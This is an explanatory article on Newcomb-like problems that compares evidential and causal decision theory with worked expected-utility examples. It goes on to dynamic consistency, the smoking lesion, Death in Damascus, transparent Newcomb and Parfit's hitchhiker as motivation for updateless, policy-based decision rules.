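# Newcomb-like problems, dynamic consistency and updateless decision rules

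## Decision rules, predictors and policies

Newcomb-like problems are decision problems in which a predictor forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast. They are named after a puzzle about two boxes that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960. Philosophers have argued over them for more than fifty years because decision rules that agree in ordinary life recommend different choices in these problems. A related dispute concerns plans that look best to an agent before some piece of evidence arrives but no longer look best afterward. Predictors can cause this reversal even in an agent whose wishes never change. Since about 2009, some theorists have proposed updateless decision rules to try to prevent it.

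Decision theory studies the reasoning behind an agent's choices, where an agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a single person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents the normative branch of the subject as a minimal account of rationality. It covers how an agent's beliefs and desires should fit together and what she should then choose, but not whether the desires are worthy or the beliefs sensible. The orthodox account is expected utility theory, on which she should prefer the option with the greatest average value, judged by her own beliefs and desires. Both sides in the oldest dispute over predictors accept this theory but disagree about how to calculate the average.

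### Two ways to score an act

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a convenient everyday case. A student wonders whether to study for an exam. Studying and not studying are her acts. She does not know whether she will pass, and the ways in which such an open matter can turn out are the states. An act and a state together fix an outcome, for instance a pass after a dull week, and a utility is a number for how much she wants that outcome. Her utilities are these:

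| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| She studies | 1 | −8 |
| She does not study | 5 | −2 |

The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful. Someone who is indifferent between a sure holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam has placed Bangkok three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat a dollar as one unit of utility instead of measuring utilities this way, which is harmless in most of the puzzles about predictors.

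The student should study, because the row she picks in her table affects which column she is likely to end up in. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she doesn't. Her expected utility, which is the average of the utilities in a row weighted by these probabilities, is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 if she studies and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 if she doesn't. She would go wrong if she only compared the utilities within each column. Not studying is better both if she passes (5 against 1) and if she fails (−2 against −8), but this comparison ignores how studying changes her chance of passing.

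But what exactly is "the probability of passing if she studies"? On one reading it is a conditional probability in the textbook sense, P(s | a), the probability of the state and the act together divided by the probability of the act. Using it gives the rule of evidential decision theory (EDT), whose classic exposition is Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* of 1965:

EDT score of act a = Σₛ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

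The sum runs over the states s, and U(a, s) is the utility of doing a when s holds. An act's score is, in effect, how welcome it would be to learn that one will perform it.

Conditional probability records evidence of any kind, however, including evidence that has nothing to do with influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Heads on the first toss makes heads on the second more probable, yet the first toss does nothing to the second. Causal decision theorists hold that a choice should track only what the act brings about, so they put a different quantity in the same place:

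CDT score of act a = Σₛ P(s | do(a)) × U(a, s)

Here do(a) stands for an intervention. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains interventions using a model in which an equation determines each variable from its causes. Intervening on the act means replacing its equation with the chosen value and recomputing the variables downstream. Variables upstream of the act do not change.

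David Lewis gave causal decision theory (CDT) another form in 1981 that needs no special probabilities. Let k be a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. Then

CDT score of act a = Σₖ P(k) × U(a, k)

The weights P(k) are not conditional on the act, because nothing the agent does now can change which causal hypothesis is true. Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and Brian Skyrms developed other versions of causal decision theory, which recommend the same acts wherever their background assumptions hold. In all of these formulas, the probabilities are the agent's degrees of belief. Sjölander complains, with some justice, that decision theorists say this but seldom formally distinguish the agent's beliefs from the facts they are about.

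To compare the rules in the exam case, suppose the student's 90% and 20% arise as follows. If the exam is easy, she passes whether or not she studies. If it is hard, she fails without studying, and studying may or may not be enough for her to pass.

| Causal hypothesis | Probability | Utility if she studies | Utility if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy paper | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| Hard paper, study would be enough | 0.7 | 1 | −2 |
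| Hard paper, study would not be enough | 0.1 | −8 | −2 |

Lewis's formula gives 0.2 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.1 for studying and 1.0 − 1.4 − 0.2 = −0.6 for not studying, the same numbers as before. They match because the student's choice tells her nothing about which row of this table is true, so studying correlates with passing only through its effects. More generally, Yudkowsky and Soares state that EDT and CDT agree in simple settings, where events correlate with the agent's act if and only if the act causes them. If the decision to study were itself a sign that the exam paper was going to be easy, P(pass | study) would be higher than studying alone could make it, and the EDT and CDT scores could differ.

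According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, evidential and causal theorists accuse each other of a version of the student's error. Both agree that the states in a decision table must be independent of the acts before one may weight them by unconditional probabilities, but evidential theorists mean probabilistic independence and causal theorists mean causal independence. The choice between these makes no difference in the exam example.

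### Acts after the evidence, policies before it

The probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 are the student's prior, her probabilities before she makes an observation. Suppose that before the student decides, the lecturer will announce whether the paper is easy or hard. Each possible announcement begins a branch, one of the mutually exclusive courses of events that the prior allows.

Suppose she hears "hard". Updating, or conditionalization, means replacing the prior with the probabilities conditional on what she has heard. She strikes out the easy row and rescales the others to sum to one, which gives a probability of 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 that study would be enough and 0.125 that it would not. Studying now scores 0.875 × 1 + 0.125 × (−8) = −0.125, and not studying scores −2. Her prospects have got worse, but studying is clearly the better act. If she had heard "easy", studying would have scored 1 and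 going out 5, so she would have gone out.

She could also have deliberated the day before. She would then have chosen a policy, a function that assigns an act to every observation she might make. With two possible announcements and two acts, there are four policies, and she could have scored each one using the prior.

| If "easy" | If "hard" | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Study | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.125) = 0.1 |
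| Study | Don't study | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.4 |
| Don't study | Study | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−0.125) = 0.9 |
| Don't study | Don't study | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 |

Two of these policies ignore the announcement, and they score just what the bare acts scored earlier. The best policy is to study only for a hard paper. (The number of policies grows quickly. Ten possible observations and two acts already make 1,024.)

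Her choice on hearing "hard" can be judged ex post or ex ante. Ex post, after the evidence has arrived, she scores acts with updated probabilities, and the easy branch drops out of the calculation. Ex ante, before the evidence arrives, she scores whole policies with the prior, and the easy branch is still in the sum. In her case the two judgements coincide. Policies that differ only in what she does after "hard", such as those in the third and fourth rows, contain the same term for the easy branch, 0.2 × 5, so it cancels. This leaves the ex post comparison with both sides multiplied by 0.8, the prior probability of hearing "hard", which cannot change which side is larger.

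### Dynamic consistency

An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it judges best in advance is still the one it judges best at each later step. It is inconsistent if it would sometimes strictly prefer to commit early to a choice different from the one it would make in the moment.

The web forum LessWrong, in its article on updateless decision theory, gives hyperbolic discounting of future rewards as an example that involves no predictor. Suppose a person divides the value of any sum by one plus the number of weeks she must wait. A hundred dollars today is worth 100 to her and two hundred dollars in two weeks about 67, so she takes the hundred. A year before the same choice, the hundred is worth about 1.9 to her and the two hundred about 3.6, so she wants to wait, but she knows that she won't when the day comes. Someone who sets an early alarm in the evening and silences it in the morning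 is in much the same position. Discounting by a fixed percentage per week prevents this reversal, because the ratio between the values of the two rewards is then the same whenever she compares them.

Ulysses is a more famous example. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast because he foresees that the sirens' song will make him want to stay on their island. His wishes change on the way, as the impatient person's do, whereas the student keeps the same wishes and only learns something. Some formal arguments suggest that an agent with settled wishes who learns in the proper way is safe from reversals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Peter Hammond's result that only an agent who maximises expected utility and updates by conditionalization can plan to follow whatever path through a sequence of choices looked best at the start.

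### Predictors

A predictor is anything in the environment that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast. Writers in the forum literature often call it Omega and describe it as nearly omniscient, which makes the subject sound more exotic than necessary. A bank is a predictor when it decides whether to lend based on how often people with similar records have repaid. So is a card player who reads an opponent's face for signs of a bluff and bets accordingly. In the textbook's version of Newcomb's problem, a demon scans your brain the night before you choose. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor to use a mental model of the agent, notes on scratch paper, or a computer simulation. In the most extreme case, the predictor runs a perfect copy of a deterministic agent and observes what it does.

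None of these methods requires the future to act on the past. The prediction and your choice match because they have a common source: the state of your brain last night, which produced the scan and later produces your choice. With a copy, the match can be very close. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048, you can be fairly sure what the other displays, though no signal has passed between them. Proponents of the different rules agree that such a match doesn't require backward causation, but disagree about whether it should count in deciding what to do.

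The predictor doesn't have to be infallible either. It is right 99% of the time in Yudkowsky and Soares's version and 95% of the time in the textbook's, but the definition allows much lower accuracy. A percentage alone can also mislead. If nine borrowers in ten repay, a banker who forecasts "will repay" for everyone is right 90% of the time, but her forecasts carry no information about any particular borrower. The relevant measure is how much more often she forecasts repayment for those who would repay than for those who wouldn't.

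Suppose a lender judges from applicants' faces whether they intend to repay, but is not very good at it. She lends to 70% of those who intend to repay and 40% of those who intend to keep the money. The loan is worth 100 to an applicant, repaying it costs 20, and there are no courts, no second loan and no reputation to protect. Before the interview, the policy "repay if I get the loan" has an expected value of 0.7 × 80 = 56, and the policy "keep it if I get the loan" has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 = 40. The applicant therefore does better with the policy of repaying, even though the lender is a poor judge of intentions.

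After the interview, the applicant has the money and knows that the lender said yes. When she updates on this, she rules out the branch in which the lender refused, as the student ruled out the easy paper, and compares only 80 with 100. This time the two judgements disagree, although her preferences have not changed since that morning and she has updated correctly. Should she choose the act that scores best now, or the act required by the policy that scored best before she knew the lender's decision?

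## Newcomb's problem and other cases where the prediction is hidden

The loan applicant knows the lender's answer when she decides whether to repay. In Newcomb's problem, the oldest and most disputed predictor case, the agent has to choose without knowing what the predictor did. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969.

A predictor with an excellent record has set out two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the second box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). The predictor put the million in the second box if it expected you to one-box, and left it empty if it expected you to two-box or to let a random event decide. You know all of this, and the predictor made its prediction and filled the boxes before you began to choose. Most later versions make the first box transparent, but Schmidtz and Wright (2008)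 point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that both were opaque in the original. The change is harmless, because you know the first box holds $1,000 either way.

| | Second box full | Second box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### The two arguments

EDT weights the columns by their probabilities conditional on the act. Let p be the probability that the predictor is right, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers, and let a dollar be one unit of utility. Then

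EDT score of one-boxing = p × 1,000,000

EDT score of two-boxing = (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005, where p is the predictor's accuracy. At 99% accuracy, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. At 60%, about what a shrewd acquaintance might manage, one-boxing is still ahead, with $600,000 against $401,000.

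CDT's argument for two-boxing is that the predictor has already acted, so nothing you do now will change whether the second box is full or empty. If it is full, you get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking only the second. If it is empty, you get $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking only the second. Two-boxing leaves you $1,000 better off in either case, so it dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does better in every state, and you should two-box. The CDT formula gives the same result. If q is your probability that the second box is full, one-boxing scores 1,000,000q and two-boxing scores 1,000,000q + 1,000, which is higher whatever q is.

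In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), the columnist Martin Gardner printed Nozick's reply to readers who had written to *Scientific American* about the problem. One physicist had suggested that the second box might be neither full nor empty until somebody opened it, like a particle in a quantum experiment. Nozick asked him to imagine that the far side of the box is glass and that someone has been looking in for a week. If this observer is your friend, you also know that she hopes you'll take both boxes, whatever she has seen.

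But dominance reasoning is not always safe, as the exam example showed. Many of Gardner's correspondents held that it applies only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, which rules it out in Newcomb's problem, where your act is strong evidence about the contents of the box. Causal theorists require only causal independence. Your act affects the state in the exam example but not in Newcomb's problem, so they accept the dominance argument for two-boxing.

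### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Suppose a thousand one-boxers and a thousand two-boxers face a predictor that is right 99% of the time.

| | Second box full | Second box empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 one-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| 1,000 two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers often ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Everyone can foresee the difference in the last column, so it isn't bad luck. Two-boxers themselves, as Nozick stressed, fully expect to leave with $1,000 and are not trying to outwit the predictor. If the purpose of choosing is to get what one wants, it seems odd to call a way of choosing rational when it predictably gets so much less.

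Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, giving nearly all the full boxes to people who will pass up a free $1,000 and nearly all the empty ones to people who will sensibly take what is left. They think a fair comparison is between people with the same options, which means reading down the columns of the table. Two-boxers end up richer both among people with full boxes and among people with empty ones. William Bamberger, an economist, argued in his letter to Gardner that the one-boxer compares the average payoffs of two groups of people rather than the payoffs open to one person. One-boxers answer that the predictor fills the box according to the choice it expects, whatever reasoning leads to that choice, and that $1,001,000 was never a real possibility for someone whose choice it predicts well.

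This table alone cannot settle the dispute between EDT and CDT. The row averages are EDT's conditional expectations expressed as head counts, and the comparison within columns is CDT's dominance argument. Someone who already accepts one of these ways of scoring an act will find its comparison obvious and the other irrelevant.

*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020), a short play, shows how bad both rules can look when the outcomes are pain rather than money. Professor Causey keeps putting his finger into electrical outlets that scan the brains of people who approach. If an outlet predicts that someone will touch it, it shocks him if he does and gives him a slightly worse shock from a distance if he doesn't. If it predicts that he won't touch it, it gives no shock, and it plays a pleasant melody if he touches it anyway. Touching is better whatever the outlet has predicted, so Causey touches every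 outlet and gets a shock every time, while children and cats walk past unharmed.

His colleague Professor Evidentia wants to spare a visitor pain. Last week a device predicted whether Evidentia would shock the visitor today, and it gave the visitor twenty shocks if it predicted that she wouldn't. Evidentia therefore decides to shock the visitor, because doing so is evidence that the visitor will have suffered one shock in total rather than twenty. The visitor remembers what happened last week and begs her not to. Like the friend behind the glass, the visitor has the same goal as the agent and more evidence, and she opposes what EDT recommends.

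Elga argues that the two situations have the same structure, so anyone who condemns Causey should approve of Evidentia, and vice versa. Most people nevertheless feel that both professors are mad. Elga suspects that incidental details mislead us in at least one of the stories. For instance, it is hard to imagine an outlet without half-believing that it is an ordinary one. So a quick verdict about a colourful predictor case is weak evidence for either rule.

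David Lewis thought Newcomb's problem showed that EDT is a policy of managing the news, because it recommends acting to get good news rather than good results. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with this criticism of EDT but deny that Newcomb's problem proves it, because some non-evidential rules also recommend one-boxing.

Opinion on Newcomb's problem has never settled. Nozick reported in 1969, in a passage quoted in a review of the collection *Newcomb's Problem*, that the friends and students he asked split almost evenly and that each half thought the other silly. Of the first 148 letters to Gardner's column that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Professional philosophers leaned towards two boxes when Bourget and Chalmers questioned them for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*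 shows that, of the 1,071 who answered and knew the problem, 39% accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31% towards one. Among the 48 decision theorists, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. These specialists have thought longest about the arguments, but they are a small group, and many of them learned the subject from the causal theorists who shaped it.

### A twin in place of the predictor

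The causalist reply relies on someone handing out rewards, and the prisoner's dilemma against a twin has no such person. You and your psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each of you cares only about your own money. Each of you can either defect, by pressing a button that gives yourself $1,000, or cooperate, by pressing a button that gives the other $1,000,000.

| | Your twin cooperates | Your twin defects |
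|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

With these sums, the payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and your twin's choice takes the place of the second box. CDT recommends defecting, since your choice has no effect on hers. EDT recommends cooperating if the probability that she chooses as you do exceeds 0.5005. Two similar agents who follow CDT will leave with $1,000 each, while two who follow EDT will leave with $1,000,000 each.

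*Cheating Death in Damascus* uses the twin to introduce functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent asks what would happen if the function that produces her decision had a different output. Your twin runs the same function, or something very close to it, so you would both defect if the function's output were "defect" and both cooperate if it were "cooperate". Mutual cooperation is better for you, so you cooperate. EDT gives the same answer, but FDT counts the match between the twins because one computation produces both choices, not simply because one choice is evidence of the other.

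A causal theorist can say that an agent with a cooperating twin would have done better still by defecting. This comparison depends on the two cells in which the twins act differently, and those cells cannot occur if the twins are exact duplicates with exactly the same experiences and nothing random happens in either room. That looks like a serious fault in CDT. A causal theorist can reply that if you are deterministic, every act except the one you will perform is incompatible with your past, even in an ordinary choice between tea and coffee, and you still have to consider such acts when you deliberate. So the impossibility of the two cells doesn't by itself refute CDT, but it does make the twin case harder for CDT than Newcomb's boxes.

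Real opponents are rarely duplicates, and the case for cooperating weakens as the players become less alike. The statistician Radford Neal recommends defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, on the usual assumption that each player cares only about her own payoff.

### Common causes and tickles

An act can also be evidence of something it does not influence when there is no predictor or twin. In his reply to Gardner's readers, Nozick describes a man who knows that his father was either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a leaning towards scholarship. The man slightly prefers being an academic to being a professional baseball player. But becoming an academic would be evidence that S was his father and that he will die young himself, so he takes up baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since nobody can choose who his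 father was. The example persuaded him that dominance reasoning can be sound even when the acts are evidence about the states, and hence that the readers were wrong to require probabilistic independence.

The better-known version is the smoking lesion. It is set in an imaginary world where a genetic lesion causes cancer and also inclines people to smoke, but smoking does not cause cancer. Statisticians call this confounding. In LessWrong's statement of the problem, smoking and cancer have no further correlation once the presence or absence of the lesion is fixed.

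Suppose, for example, that half the population has the lesion, and that 80% of people with it smoke, compared with 20% of people without it. Half the people with the lesion get cancer, whether or not they smoke, and nobody else does. Then 40% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers get cancer. Let the pleasure of smoking have a utility of 10 and cancer a utility of −100. EDT, applied directly to these frequencies, scores smoking at 10 − 40 = −30 and abstaining at −10, so it recommends abstaining. CDT uses the overall cancer rate of 25% for both acts. It scores smoking at 10 − 25 = −15 and abstaining at −25, so it recommends smoking. Almost everyone agrees with CDT here, because abstaining gives up the pleasure of smoking without preventing cancer.

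Defenders of EDT usually answer with the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells developed around 1981. The lesion presumably gets people to smoke by giving them a craving, and a person can notice this craving (the "tickle") before she decides. Suppose the craving is as good a sign of the lesion as smoking was. A woman who feels it then has an 80% chance of having the lesion, and so a 40% chance of cancer. If the lesion affects her choice only through the craving, these figures are the same whether or not she smokes. EDT now scores smoking at 10 − 40 = −30 and abstaining at −40. For a woman who feels no craving, the chance of cancer is 10%, and the scores are 0 for smoking and −10 for abstaining. EDT recommends smoking in both cases, as CDT does.

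Nozick had already noticed the weakness in his own example that this defence relies on, which is that the man should learn about as much from his preference for academic life as from his choice. Sjölander adds that if an agent's decision rule and beliefs completely determine her act, and the lesion affects neither, then the lesion does not affect what she does. The correlation in the population must come from people who follow neither EDT nor CDT, and it is doubtful that a careful follower of EDT should apply it to herself.

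But the defence requires considerable self-knowledge. An agent may misread her own desires, or the lesion may affect a part of the process that she cannot observe. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) notes that critics have argued that both the tickle defence and ratification fail to reconcile EDT with CDT. Ratification requires that an act still look best on the supposition that one has decided on it. Khan instead builds on Huttegger's theory of deliberation, which does bring the two rules' recommendations together. Work on the topic continues, with Easwaran, Levinstein and Shear's *Tickles, iteration, and habits* appearing in *Theory and Decision* in March 2026.

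The tickle defence is also awkward for anyone who favours EDT for recommending one-boxing. If you can detect in yourself whatever the predictor detected, your choice gives you no further evidence about the second box, so EDT recommends taking both.

### Does the answer depend on how the predictor works?

Two papers from 2026 argue that it does. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, starts with predictors that could exist today, which would use statistical patterns in what kinds of people make each choice. These could be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, but Neal holds that it is still rational to take both boxes. He argues that near-perfect prediction, however, would require simulating the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of the mind, the right processing is enough for consciousness, so the simulation would be conscious too. You could not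 tell whether you were the person or the simulation, and under that uncertainty CDT recommends one-boxing. Neal concludes that CDT is right in every version of the problem.

A simple statistical predictor shows how much the first half of this depends on what the participant knows. Suppose half the participants are under 40, and 60% of them one-box, compared with 40% of the older half. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone under 40 and two-boxing for everyone else. Its forecasts are correct for 60% of the one-boxers and 60% of the two-boxers, so EDT seems to favour one-boxing, by $600,000 to $401,000. But a 30-year-old who knows the method is certain that her second box is full. Given her age, her choice tells her nothing more about it, so EDT recommends taking both boxes and getting $1,001,000.

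Neal excludes such cases from Newcomb's problem by requiring that nothing a participant knows should make more than a small difference to her probability, given her choice, that the prediction is correct. EDT and CDT can therefore disagree about a statistical predictor only when it uses something that the participant cannot observe in herself or does not know how to interpret. In those cases, a description of the mechanism gives an evidential theorist no new reason to two-box, because one-boxing is still better news as long as the accuracy exceeds 0.5005. The description does make two-boxing feel more natural, since it shows that the predictor relies on correlations and does not read minds.

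The second half of Neal's argument is stronger, on certain assumptions. Let s be your probability that you are the simulation. If you are, then one-boxing causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the real participant's box. If you are not, it costs you $1,000. CDT favours one-boxing when s × 1,000,000 is greater than (1 − s) × 1,000, which needs an s of only about 0.001. At s = 0.5 the expected gain is $499,500. (Neal adds that if the simulations are somewhat unreliable and the predictor runs several, the participant may do best to choose at random.)

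The calculation assumes that a simulated participant cares about money that somebody else will spend. If she cares only about what happens to herself, she has no causal reason to one-box. It also assumes that you could be the simulation. If a predictor could reach 99% accuracy without reproducing anyone's thoughts, perhaps by using some unusually revealing feature of the brain, CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. Neal's conclusion therefore applies to predictors that use simulation, and it extends to all accurate predictors only if he is right that nothing else could achieve such accuracy.

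In the other 2026 paper, Sjölander asks which rule a policy-maker should teach a whole population. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast would rise if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. If the agents' beliefs are accurate and the predictor is good enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, the population does better with CDT when Δ is less than the small sum divided by the large one, which is 0.001 with the usual sums.

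This threshold is similar to the earlier one. EDT recommends one-boxing when 2p − 1, the difference between how often one-boxers and two-boxers find the second box full, exceeds 0.001. Sjölander's Δ measures how much the rule itself would change how often that box is full. For the predictor that goes by age, 2p − 1 is 0.2 but Δ is zero, because adopting EDT doesn't change anyone's age. If the participants don't know its method, teaching them EDT costs them $1,000 each. With a scanner that detects which rule a person follows, Δ could be close to 1, and teaching participants EDT would gain each of them nearly $999,000.

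So the mechanism matters to "Why ain'cha rich?", because the wealth of one-boxers supports their rule only to the extent that the rule caused their boxes to be filled. But even if Δ is 1, a causal theorist need not leave the thousand behind. She can agree that it would have been worth becoming a one-boxer before the scan, and still point out that she is choosing after it, when her choice can't affect what the boxes contain.

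### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, CDT's advice is stable because two-boxing scores $1,000 more whatever you expect to do. Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a case where CDT's advice is unstable, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* works through a version with a small cost added. You are in Damascus, and Death tells you he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. You value your life at $1,000 and will lose it if you and Death are in the same city tomorrow. He chose his city yesterday, based on a perfect prediction of your choice, and he cannot switch cities.

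Suppose you are 90% confident that you will stay. Then you are also 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT, you hold this probability fixed while comparing the acts, so staying scores 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 and fleeing scores 0.9 × 1,000 − 1 = 899. CDT therefore recommends fleeing. But once you expect to flee, you should expect Death to be in Aleppo, and CDT then recommends staying.

James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, both causal theorists, let the agent keep revising her confidence as she learns from her own calculations. If she does this gradually, her confidence that she will stay settles at 50.05%, where the two acts score the same. This figure matches the accuracy threshold in Newcomb's problem only because the ratio of the small stake to the large one is again one to a thousand, but here it is a degree of confidence. Joyce then permits either act, while Arntzenius thinks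 the theory determines only what she should believe. Under EDT, she should stay and save her dollar, because with a perfect predictor she dies either way, so staying scores 0 and fleeing scores −1. A causal agent who flees pays a dollar to die in Aleppo, which is hard to defend as the result of careful deliberation.

Death's warning comes before the choice but rules nothing out, because he would have given it whichever city he had picked. Likewise, the second box in Newcomb's problem stays closed until you choose, and your twin's door stays shut until you have pressed a button. With only one possible observation, a policy is just an act, and an evidential agent gets the same result whether she scores it the day before or on the spot. A causal agent may wish she had committed herself before the scan, but only because she could still have influenced the prediction then, not because she has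 since learned anything about it. These cases therefore separate EDT from CDT by the kind of dependence each rule counts, but they don't test whether an agent should update. That requires a prediction whose result the agent sees before she acts, as she would if both boxes were transparent.

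## Cases where the agent sees the result of the prediction first

Suppose the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. You can see whether the million is there before you choose, but your chance of seeing it still depends on what the predictor expected you to do. The loan applicant was in the same position. In such problems, the predictor forecasts how an agent would respond to a certain observation, then uses the forecast to decide whether to let her make that observation.

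The agent's policy therefore determines what she does after the observation and, through the predictor, affects how likely she is to make the observation at all. Once she has updated, her calculation leaves out the second effect, because the probability of what she has already seen is 1 whatever she does next. Updateful rules, which score acts with updated probabilities as EDT and CDT ordinarily do, therefore ignore this effect.

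### Transparent Newcomb

Gary Drescher described the glass-box version in 2006. As Yudkowsky and Soares state it, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it predicts that you will leave the $1,000 behind when you see that both boxes are full. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and you see that the second box is full. Under EDT, taking both boxes scores $1,001,000 and taking only the second scores $1,000,000, because you can see the contents and your choice gives you no further evidence about them. CDT gives the same two scores, because your choice cannot remove the money. If the second box is empty, the better choice under both rules is to take the $1,000.

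Agents that follow either rule therefore take both boxes whatever they see, so a good predictor nearly always leaves their second box empty. An evidential agent averages $990,000 when the boxes are opaque but $11,000 when they are glass.

The predictor could instead forecast your response to an empty box, and fill the box if it expects you to leave the $1,000 even then. The best policy is different in that version. With 99% accuracy in both versions, the four possible policies have these average winnings:

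| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Predictor forecasts the response to a full box | Predictor forecasts the response to an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 | $990,990 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 | $11,000 |

If the predictor forecasts what you would do on seeing a full box, the best policy is to leave the $1,000 behind when you see the million. If it forecasts what you would do on seeing an empty box, the best policy is to leave the $1,000 behind when you see that the box is empty, which means going home with nothing one time in a hundred. Many people who would accept the first sacrifice would probably refuse the second, although the two policies are worth almost the same in advance.

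The wiki article *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, on Arbital, points out that no predictor can, with every agent, follow the seemingly simpler rule of filling the box whenever it expects the agent to end up taking only one. If someone takes both boxes when the second is full and only one when it is empty, her choice will prove the predictor wrong whatever it does with the box. If someone takes one box when the second is full and both when it is empty, either forecast would come true, so the rule doesn't determine whether the predictor should fill the box.

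In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) generalize from agents like these. A predictor cannot correctly announce a forecast to an agent who always does the opposite of what she hears. But if several forecasts would each come true once announced, the predictor can steer the agent by choosing which one to announce. She can protect herself because she chooses how to respond to each possible forecast.

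The predictor's record in Arbital's version also shows only that it rarely fills the box for people who would take both, not how often it leaves the box empty for people who would take only a full one. Everyone who has seen a full box has taken only that box. Some people who found an empty one were indignant and insisted that they would have left the $1,000. Arbital replies that they are probably wrong about themselves, given the predictor's accuracy in the cases anyone can check, but this inference is too hasty. A very cautious predictor might fill the box for one would-be one-boxer in a thousand and for nobody else. Its record would be perfect, but a willingness to leave the $1,000 beside a full box would be worth only $999 on average, compared with $979,010 in the table.

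### Parfit's hitchhiker

A stranded motorist faces much the same choice in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He offers the only other driver, a stranger, a great reward for taking him home, but he can't pay until they get there. He is a hopeless liar, whose blushes or tone of voice always give him away, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows that he wouldn't pay. The stranger can tell, and leaves him in the desert for the night.

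Later writers raised the stakes. In GreaterWrong's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, from a site that mirrors LessWrong, the traveller is dying of thirst and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who spent his career studying facial expressions. Both of them are entirely selfish. Yudkowsky and Soares set the fare at $1,000, which the hitchhiker would withdraw from a cash machine in the city, and value his death at a loss of $1,000,000. Their driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. If she is equally likely to misjudge someone who would pay and someone who wouldn't, the expected costs of the two policies are:

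Cost of paying on arrival = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990

Cost of refusing on arrival = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000

Once the hitchhiker is in the city, paying costs him $1,000 and refusing costs him nothing. He refuses under CDT because nothing he does now can put him back in the desert. He also refuses under EDT because he already knows that he survived, so paying would give him no further evidence of it. A follower of either rule can foresee this while he is still in the desert, and the driver can tell from his face that he won't pay and leaves him there.

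If her error rates are equal, paying is the better policy once her accuracy exceeds about 50.03%, so she doesn't need Ekman's talent.

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure as a version of transparent Newcomb in which the predictor forecasts how the agent will respond to a full box. Suppose the agent takes the $1,000 if the second box is empty. She then ends up with $1,001,000 if the second box is full and she takes both, $1,000,000 if it is full and she takes only that one, and $1,000 if it is empty. Subtracting $1,001,000 from each amount gives 0, −$1,000 and −$1,000,000, which are the hitchhiker's payoffs for riding free, riding and paying, and dying.

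Even so, some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing is responsible, because money stands out in one story and death in the other, and because cheating someone who saved your life is a betrayal. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust. That seems right, but it weakens the intuition for paying as much as the intuition for taking both boxes. Most of us would pay the driver because we had promised to, but the problem stipulates an agent who gives promises no weight.

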